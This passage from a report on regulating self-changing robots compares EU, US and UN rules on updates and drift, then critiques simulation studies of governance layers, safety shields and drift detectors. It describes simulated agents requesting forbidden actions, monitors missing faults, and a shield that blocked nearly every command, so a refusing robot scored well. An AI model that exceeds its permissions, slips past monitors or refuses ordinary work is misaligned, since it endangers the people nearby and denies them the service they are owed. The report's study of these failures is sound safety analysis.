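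A robot that is legally a medical device would remain directly under the AI Act, because the Omnibus moved only machinery out of the Act's direct scope. A hospital could therefore have a rehabilitation robot that is subject to Article 43(4) and a linen robot that is not.

### Change plans for American medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some future changes to a medical device when it authorises the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, and if a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022.

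The FDA's guidance recommends a plan with three parts, which the hospital robot can illustrate even though a trolley that carries linen would not normally be a medical device.

| Part of the plan | Possible content for the hospital robot |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | retraining the navigation model on recordings from the two wards |
| Modification protocol | which recordings to use, how to retrain, which tests the new model must pass, and how to install and monitor it |
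| Impact assessment | the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the protocol controls the risks |

If the protocol required an average passing distance of at least 1.1 metres on the original test course, the new model would fail. The manufacturer could retrain it, abandon it, or ask the FDA to authorise it separately.

One public example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020. In its 2021 action plan for AI software, the agency highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan to incorporate future modifications.

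Changes outside a plan generally need a new submission if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, manufacturers of devices cleared through the agency's usual route should compare a changed device with the version the agency last cleared, rather than with its most recent version, and consider the cumulative effect of all changes since that clearance.

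Of these regimes, the American system is the closest to the limit on total change needed in the grip example. Like that limit, it covers only the quantities that somebody chooses to measure.

### Approved cars and their updates

Under the United Nations regulations for road vehicles, which many countries apply, a government authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer sells it. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive cars on motorways. Manufacturers must have a process for monitoring safety-relevant incidents that these systems cause and for correcting weaknesses that appear after sale. They must also report critical incidents to the authority.

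UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to assess and record, before each software update, whether it affects an approved system. Software relevant to the approval carries an identification number, which must change if an update leads to a new or extended approval. An inspector can use this number to check whether the software in a car matches what the authority approved.

This arrangement gives the authority a larger role in updates than the EU's machinery rules do. But the monitoring largely covers incidents, so if a similar rule applied to hospital robots, a fall in the average passing distance might not be reported until a patient was hurt. The update rules also assume that the manufacturer installs the new software, so they would be less suited to a car that learned by itself.

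The United States, where Waymo's taxis passed the school buses, has no such approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates defects and oversees recalls afterwards.

### The new navigation model under each regime

The table applies each set of rules to the new model as if the hospital robot fell under all of them. It uses the EU rules as they will stand once they apply.

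| Regime | If the manufacturer planned the change | If it did not | Who judges the change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | no new assessment | new assessment only if the added risk makes certain new protection necessary | whoever makes the change |
| EU AI Act | no new assessment if the change was part of the original one | new assessment if it affects compliance or the intended purpose | the provider |
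| US medical devices | no new submission if the model passes the tests in the authorised plan | new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | the manufacturer |
| UN vehicle rules | the approval may still need an extension | the same | the manufacturer, then the approval authority |

Planning a change in advance helps the manufacturer in three of the four regimes, but the quality of scrutiny varies. In the United States, the FDA reviews the plan before anyone uses it. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer that assesses its own product can both write the plan and decide whether a change falls within it.

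Whether a change was planned is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A planned update could increase close passes a hundredfold, while an unplanned change might only alter the robot's route back to its charger.

### Cumulative change and the duty to notice it

None of these laws specifies how much drift counts as a modification. Fifteen updates that each reduced the average passing distance by 2 centimetres would have the same effect as the new navigation model. The FDA's guidance leaves manufacturers to judge when the cumulative change becomes significant. Under the AI Act, the cumulative change matters if it affects compliance, but the Act sets no minimum passing distance. A hospital that wants a numerical limit has to put it in the technical documentation or the contract.

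Deciding when to reassess a robot is even harder if the robot learns. An update has a date and a version, but when a robot gradually moves closer to people, by 1 centimetre each month, there is no obvious day to reassess it.

The records that the Machinery Regulation requires may not go back far enough to show the whole change. For self-evolving machines, data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must be kept for one year. If those data include passing distances, and a robot's distance shrinks by 1 centimetre a month, it will fall from 1.2 to 0.9 metres in 30 months, but the remaining records will show only about the last 12 centimetres of that decline. The log of safety-software versions must be kept for five years, but it won't help if the robot changed without an upload. The Regulation requires both sets of records only so that authorities can check compliance on request,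 not so that a hospital can look for drift.

It is also unclear who has to detect the drift. Under the AI Act, the provider must run the monitoring system. The deployer, here the hospital, must monitor the robot according to the provider's instructions and report risks and serious incidents. Eide and Holt acknowledge they haven't worked out which of the two would be responsible for ARC's permission to operate.

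For machinery, the division of monitoring duties between provider and deployer may become less clear. The Omnibus requires the Commission to carry over the provider's duty from Article 72, but does not list Article 26, which contains the deployer's. The manufacturer may then have to monitor a robot whose movements it can't see unless the hospital agrees to share the logs.

Under the Machinery Regulation, users must be able to test a machine's safety functions where applicable, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment and procedures the tests need. A nurse or technician at the hospital could use these to check whether the robot still stops in time. To look for drift, the hospital would also need the manufacturer's original measurements of passing distance.

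## Tests of runtime governance in simulation and in the field

The Machinery Regulation will let a hospital test whether its robot still stops in time, but testing whether runtime governance keeps a robot within its approval as the robot changes takes much longer. Someone would have to run the robot for months while it learned, wore down and received updates, and repeatedly compare its behaviour with the certified baseline. Three simulation studies from 2026 address parts of this question, mostly by injecting a fault during a single task.

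### Faults in the middle of a task

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a governance layer that checks each action before the robot takes it, monitors the robot while it acts, and chooses how to recover if something goes wrong. They simulated a robot arm on a mobile base and ran 1,000 randomised trials for each of six designs. Each trial combined one of six skills with one of four settings, such as a space shared with people.

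In about half of the trials, the agent requested an action it was not authorised to take, such as entering a forbidden zone. The governance layer intercepted 96.2 per cent of these requests, while a design with simple fixed rules intercepted 59.5 per cent. The 17 requests that got past the layer broke rules that depend on context. Qin and colleagues give the example of a skill that the robot has but is not permitted to use in that setting. ARC's distinction between capability and permission covers this kind of case.

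The layer blocked none of the 493 legitimate requests. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the unusually clear line between permitted and forbidden actions in their simulation, and they expect false rejections in real use.

Two of the other designs imitated AutoRT and RoboGuard, guards that other groups built to check a robot's plans before it acts. Both imitations also scored 96.2 per cent, because Qin and colleagues gave them the same checks as their own design. The test therefore can't show which guard is best at refusing bad requests.

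In the remaining trials, the action was legitimate at the start and the simulation then introduced a fault. The robot might use too much force, move too fast or enter a forbidden zone, or a person might come close. The robot carried on after every fault in the designs with checks only before the start, and after 22.2 per cent of faults with the governance layer.

The faults that Qin and colleagues call "runtime drift" are sudden and do not carry over from one trial to the next. The trials are therefore better evidence about sudden failures, such as the dead antenna on Fisher and colleagues' drone, than about gradual changes, such as a hospital robot passing people a little more closely each month.

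### A detection rate chosen in advance

The governance layer detected 61.3 per cent of the faults. The team had preset the simulated monitor's probability of detecting a fault to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 across four settings. These average 0.6, so a result close to 60 per cent was almost inevitable, and it does not measure how well any real detector works.

Qin and colleagues openly describe this as a mathematical property of their design. They attribute the extra 1.3 percentage points to faults that lasted long enough for the monitor to have another chance to detect them. But in a separate experiment they set the probability to 0.6 in every setting and detected only 46.9 per cent. They don't reconcile the two figures.

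The 22.2 per cent figure also needs careful interpretation. One would expect the robot to carry on if the monitor misses a fault, so the shares of faults counted as detected and as unsafe continuation should add up to 100 per cent. They add up to 83.5 per cent, leaving 16.5 per cent of faults in neither category.

The likely explanation is how the monitor handles people coming close. It responds to them only when its detection probability is above 0.7, which in the main trials was the case only in the setting shared with people. When the team raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.8 in every setting, the share of faults in neither category fell from 20.4 to 3.6 per cent. This drop of 16.8 percentage points almost exactly matches the sixth of injected faults that involved a person coming close.

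The simulation apparently doesn't count a robot carrying on beside a person as unsafe in settings where the monitor isn't set to detect people. If every missed fault counted, the robot would have carried on unsafely after about 38.7 per cent of faults instead of 22.2 per cent. The monitor detected only 24.8 per cent of the cases in which a person came close, which would be the most important figure for a hospital.

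The experiment also counted wrongly refused requests but not the monitor's false alarms, which are a drawback of high sensitivity because they lead ward staff to raise a threshold or ask for an override. With the detection probability set to 1, the layer caught 96.4 per cent of faults and the robot never carried on unsafely, but without a count of false alarms, these results don't show that a hospital should choose the highest setting.

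The recovery results also depend on chosen values. The robot recovered from 90.7 per cent of failures with the governance layer, compared with 58.0 per cent when each skill had its own safety checks and 33.4 per cent with no governance. But each attempt to reverse a reversible skill succeeded with a preset probability of 88 to 92 per cent. Overall, the robot returned to an earlier safe state in only 53.3 per cent of cases, partly because some actions can't be undone.

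The trials establish that the parts of the design do different jobs. When the team removed the monitor, the layer still refused bad requests, but the robot carried on after every fault. When they removed the recovery manager, successful recoveries fell from 93.0 to 31.1 per cent. A hospital that checked its robot's plans but didn't monitor the robot as it carried them out would have no protection against anything that went wrong after the check.

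The runtime checks are probably fast enough for real robots. The checks before each action took about half a microsecond in the simulation, and Qin and colleagues expect the messages between programs on a real robot to add 100 to 500 microseconds. A delay of 500 microseconds would add half a millimetre to the stopping distance of the hospital robot when it is moving at 1.0 metre per second.

### Detecting drift without a governance layer

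*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of 125 simulated household tasks. In 25 of them, the robot's sensors deteriorate, its responses slow down or one of its abilities changes partway through. The benchmark tests whether the robot detects the change and adjusts.

The team compared a planner with a governance filter to three without one. One of the ungoverned planners imitated SayCan, a system that estimates how likely each possible action is to work and picks the most promising. Another wrote short programs to control the robot, and the third was designed only to finish the task.

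| Result on the 25 drift tasks | Governed | SayCan-style | Program-writing | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift detected | 88% | 84% | 88% | 56% |
| Policy violations per task | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Tasks completed | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The governed planner detected drift in 22 of the 25 tasks and the SayCan-style planner in 21. Neither violated a policy, but the SayCan-style planner finished three more tasks. It had no drift detector, but as its sensors got worse, it lowered its estimates of what would work and changed its plan. A robot that tracks its own competence may therefore get some drift detection without a separate detector, although it wouldn't record what had happened or tell anyone.

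The program-writing planner's detection rate is uncertain, because the paper gives it as 40 per cent in its description of the planner but 88 per cent in the results. Each planner was also tested on only 25 drift tasks, so a difference of one task is too small to rank them.

The overall governance scores favoured the governed planner much more clearly, at 0.944 out of 1 against 0.577 to 0.723 for the others, but its lead came from abilities other than recovery and behaviour under drift, such as obeying a human who intervened and keeping a complete record. All four planners scored nearly the same on recovery and behaviour under drift, and the governed planner scored slightly lower than the rest, at 0.997. Two of the ungoverned planners obeyed none of the human interventions because they had no means of receiving one.

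Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a high score predicts fewer incidents after deployment. They would test this by comparing scores with incident rates and audit findings over time. They also mention that a future version might cover "long-horizon governance drift". Their planners used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and the SayCan-style and program-writing planners were simplified imitations, so the scores are weak evidence about today's robots.

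### A shield that stopped the robot

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) is the study most relevant to the argument for a fixed boundary. In it, a simulated robot's skills keep changing as it learns, while a layer with fixed limits is meant to check every action. Most of the findings are negative, and the paper reports them with unusual frankness.

The limits were a maximum speed, a maximum force, the edges of the workspace and a keep-out zone. The team tested this shield by giving the robot dangerous commands, such as to move too fast, push towards the edge or press down hard. The robot attempted each of six tasks 50 times with the shield and 50 times without it.

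| Task | Violations without the shield | Violations with it | Commands the shield discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 7,806 | 0 | 100.0% |
| Place an object | 9,165 | 70 | 97.9% |
| Stack two objects | 10,072 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 8,469 | 152 | 98.0% |
| Sort three objects into bins | 8,847 | 0 | 100.0% |
| Put a peg in a hole with two arms | 6,099 | 3,973 | 75.1% |

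On the five tasks with one arm, the shield prevented 98 to 100 per cent of violations. But it did so by discarding nearly everything the robot tried to do, and no attempt at any task succeeded with the shield on.

The success rates alone are weak evidence against the shield, because the robot could hardly do the tasks without it either. On four of the tasks, the team used untrained skills that moved at random. Without the shield, the robot succeeded only at the two-arm task, and only in one attempt in 50. The shield also discarded at least three quarters of the robot's commands, which is much better evidence because a robot can't work with so few of its commands getting through.

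The cause was a mistake in the settings, which placed the keep-out zone, a 10-centimetre square, in the middle of the area where the arm had to work. The shield added an 8-centimetre margin on every side, making the square 26 centimetres wide. Whenever the robot's hand was inside it, the shield replaced the whole command with zeros, even if that command would have moved the hand out.

In an earlier version of the test, the software also failed to send the hand's position to the shield. The shield therefore treated the hand as always being at the centre of the keep-out zone and blocked everything. The team fixed this before running the tests in the table, but the badly placed zone alone still immobilised the robot.

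Mehmood and colleagues' safety proof holds even for a monitor that rejects every new plan, and this shield rejected nearly every one. The team's original evaluation recorded violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not whether the robot finished its task. By those measures, a shield that blocks everything looks ideal. One of the scores in *EmbodiedGovBench* has a similar weakness. By its formula, a robot that refused every request would get full marks for staying within its authority, although the benchmark reports task success separately.

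Qin and colleagues recommend checking a boundary against a known good run before testing it with dangerous commands. The hospital could replay a normal lunch round through the monitor and check that it still lets the robot deliver lunch. It could also compare the position the monitor receives with the robot's actual position. Neither check takes long, and together they would have revealed both faults.

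In the two-arm task, the shield tracked only the first arm, so it couldn't detect the second one leaving the workspace. The same thing could happen if the hospital added an arm to its trolley and kept the old monitor.

### When the skills change

The team tested the shield only after training, on skills that had stopped changing, and never connected it to the training software. So even this study can't show whether a fixed limit holds when a skill changes from one version to the next.

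One experiment measured directly how a robot's behaviour changes. Researchers trained a two-arm robot for 20 rounds and gave it the same 100 test situations after each round. The robot's planner was frozen, and its answers were byte-for-byte identical every time. But the robot's movements changed by an average of 0.65 per round on the researchers' scale, about twice the 0.31 measured for a robot with a single policy that was free to change.

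The comparison is not entirely fair, because the first robot had ten times as much training in each round. The frozen planner also did not affect the result, since a timer decided which skill controlled the arms. But the measurement illustrates why a frozen component is weak evidence of unchanged behaviour, because a hospital that checked only the planner's hash would have found a match after all 20 rounds.

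Retraining doesn't reliably produce the same robot either. In three training runs that differed only in their random numbers, the two-arm robot's best success rates were 23, 70 and 73 per cent. If a supplier repairs a drifted skill by retraining it from scratch, the hospital can't assume that the result will behave like the skill the certifier tested.

#### Sudden damage and slow decline

In another experiment, the team trained skills for 13 rounds and, in three of those rounds, replaced the new version with one they had damaged by adding random noise. They ran the experiment four times, which gave 12 damaged versions. They then compared two protections, a gate that tests each new version before use and a detector that monitors performance afterwards.

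The gate ran the old and new versions 30 times each and rejected the new one if its score was more than 10 per cent worse. It rejected all 12 damaged versions. As the team points out, this was almost guaranteed, because the damage lowered the scores by 16 to 36 per cent. The gate also rejected 22.5 per cent of the undamaged versions, which is a more informative result. This rate varied from zero in two of the runs to half in another. Some of these rejections may have been correct, since ordinary training can also make a skill worse.

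The detector restored the previous version if performance fell more than 15 per cent below the median of the last three rounds. It caught nine of the 12 damaged versions and raised no false alarms. All three misses came in the same run, where the damage lowered measured performance by less than 15 per cent each time.

Both protections use a moving reference, so they have the weakness described earlier for drift monitors. Suppose each new version performs 5 per cent worse than the one before. The gate accepts it because the loss is under 10 per cent. The detector compares it with the median of the last three rounds, which is the score from two rounds earlier. That loss is also just under 10 per cent, so the detector does not trigger. After 14 rounds, the robot's performance has fallen by half.

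The experiment doesn't test how the protections cope with drift, because it includes only sudden damage. To test this, the team could add a little noise in every round instead of a lot in three of them, and compare the results with the original version as well as the latest.

*EmbodiedGovBench* includes a related test that updates a skill in the middle of a task, possibly changing its permissions. The governed planner noticed every update and violated no permissions afterwards, while the other planners noticed between 40 and 68 per cent of updates. But the governed planner was much worse at adapting its plan to the new version, scoring only 0.32 out of 1.

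#### What the released software lacks

Qin and colleagues compared the description of their skill-learning system with its code and found several differences:

- The version records, the gate and the rollback are in a separate program for running experiments, not in the software that would operate a robot.
- That software has no time limits, error handling or safe way to abandon a skill. It simply calls the skill and waits.
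- The force limit doesn't measure force. It multiplies the size of the commanded movement by a constant, so it is really a second speed limit.
- The log records what kind of intervention occurred and at which step, but not the robot's state or how long the action took.

Two of these omissions would matter a great deal for the robot that hands out drinks. Its 30-newton limit would not protect a paper cup if the monitor never measured the grip. A hospital could not use such a log to tell whether the robot's grip had tightened over time.

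The team also found that each of the robot's four skills was an attempt at the whole task, and that the timer switched between these attempts. The documentation had described them as separate skills for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. When the team trained one skill with the entire training budget, its best success rate averaged 95 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the four on a timer.

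The team discovered the mistaken description by reading the code; none of the experimental results had revealed it. This is a problem for certification, which relies heavily on documents. An assessor who had read the documentation and looked at the violation counts could have approved the robot in the belief that it had a working force limit, a safe fallback and four specialised skills, when it had none of these.

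### Records from real machines

None of the three studies used a physical robot. Hobbs and colleagues describe the clearest field example, an automatic ground-avoidance system that rescued an unconscious F-16 pilot in a real emergency in May 2016. The rescue shows that a boundary outside the controller can work in a real machine at very high speed.

But the system guards against a pilot's error or incapacity, not a learned controller's drift. A pilot who blacks out is impaired for seconds and normally flies safely before and afterwards. A controller that has learned to pass too close to patients will keep doing so, and may do it more often over time. The ground is also fixed, whereas the right distance from a patient depends on who is on the ward.

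A count of rescued aircraft would also be an incomplete measure of such a system's reliability. It leaves out the emergencies in which the system did nothing, perhaps because a sensor had failed or the pilot had switched it off. Judging the system would also require the number of crashes among aircraft that carried it, the number of false activations and the hours flown.

The Robotarium is a better match for a changing controller because its safety filter is applied to a new outside program in every experiment. But these programs are separate and run in a small arena with no patients, so the experiments provide little evidence about how worn brakes or a miscalibrated sensor affect a boundary over several years.

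Waymo's driverless taxis provide the longest record of changing behaviour, including problems with school buses that went on for months, but that record contains no test of a separate boundary for school buses.

#### Why field evidence builds up slowly

A robot that behaves well rarely needs its fallback, so even years of trouble-free work provide little evidence that the fallback is reliable. When the invented hospital robot was approved, the monitor intervened in 23 of every 100,000 passes. The hospital would need about 3,000 interventions without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the fallback fails no more than once in 1,000.

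At 100 passes a day, one robot would take about 357 years to produce them. A fleet of 100 would take more than three and a half years, during which some of their brakes would wear out and their software would change, so the hospital's evidence would come from robots in different conditions.

Testers can get the same number in a month by staging 100 dangerous approaches a day on a closed course, which is a good reason to inject faults instead of waiting for them. Fault injection can measure the fallback's reliability, since that requires only a supply of emergencies, but it can't measure how quickly a robot drifts on a real ward. The tester would have to choose the rate of drift in advance, just as Qin and colleagues chose their monitor's detection rate.

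A hospital could combine the two by letting the robot work normally, logging its passing and stopping distances, and taking it to the closed course every few months for a set of staged approaches. A fleet of ten would reveal a common trend in behaviour much sooner than a single robot, and repeating the staged approaches would show whether the fallback was getting weaker.

### Proposals that nobody has tested

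*ARC-2* has not been tested on a real or simulated robot, which Eide and Holt call its most important gap. They label the paper a draft for review. RiskGate's detection and false-alarm rates have not been measured either. These proposals may still be sound, but they are supported by argument rather than test results.

*ARC-2* assumes that its proxies, such as logged speeds and failed recoveries, change when the abilities scored by the certification benchmark change. Of its assumptions, this one most needs testing.

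A small experiment could check whether the proxies track the benchmark. Researchers could weaken one ability in known steps, for example by blurring the robot's camera a little more each day, and measure the proxies and run the benchmark after every step. If the benchmark score collapsed while the proxies stayed normal, the hospital would have no warning. If the proxies moved every day and the score didn't, the hospital would spend a lot of time on unnecessary tests.

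The benchmark scores must also be reliable enough that a change in score indicates a change in the robot. Human assessors have to judge some abilities, such as preserving a patient's dignity while moving them into a wheelchair. If two assessors score the same transfer differently, a lower score a year later may reflect a stricter assessor rather than a worse robot.

*ARC-2* requires a minimum level of agreement between assessors, measured by weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval must reach 0.70 for most abilities and 0.80 for those critical to safety or dignity. In a hypothetical example, assessors of dignity reach only 0.58, so dignity drops out of the certificate and a person has to supervise that aspect of every transfer. This is a sensible fallback, but it leaves the hospital without a certified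 dignity score against which to measure drift.

### Who ran the tests

Xue Qin, Simin Luan, Cong Yang and Zhijun Li co-wrote all three simulation studies. They also belong to the group behind the simulated test of update checks and the experiments on the governable individual. *EmbodiedGovBench* states that it is part of a seven-paper programme and that the earlier papers had not completed peer review. Agreement among these studies is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among separate laboratories would be.

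The benchmark's independence is a particular concern because Qin and colleagues, who advocate governance layers, also built the governed planner, simplified the competing planners and wrote the tables that define a correct decision. They plan to have outside experts check those tables. They also published results that count against their own ideas, and released code and data that would let another group repeat much of the work.

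The table compares the evidence by the time it covers, its realism and its independence from the people who designed the protection.

| Evidence | Duration | Realism | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harnessing Embodied Agents* | single tasks | simulated arm, with detection rates set in advance | designers tested their own system |
| *EmbodiedGovBench* | single tasks | simulated homes, with simplified planners | same group |
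| *Evolving Skill Modules*, shield | single tasks, after learning had stopped | simulated arms and staged dangerous commands | same group, reporting its own failures |
| *Evolving Skill Modules*, gate and detector | 13 rounds of training | simulated arms and artificial damage | same group |
| Robotarium | one experiment per program | real but small robots, no patients | outsiders write the programs |
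| F-16 ground avoidance | an emergency lasting seconds | real aircraft | nobody staged the emergency |
| Waymo and school buses | months | public roads, but no separate boundary for school buses | company's account, with evidence from regulators and schools |
| *ARC-2* and RiskGate | none | none | no test to assess |
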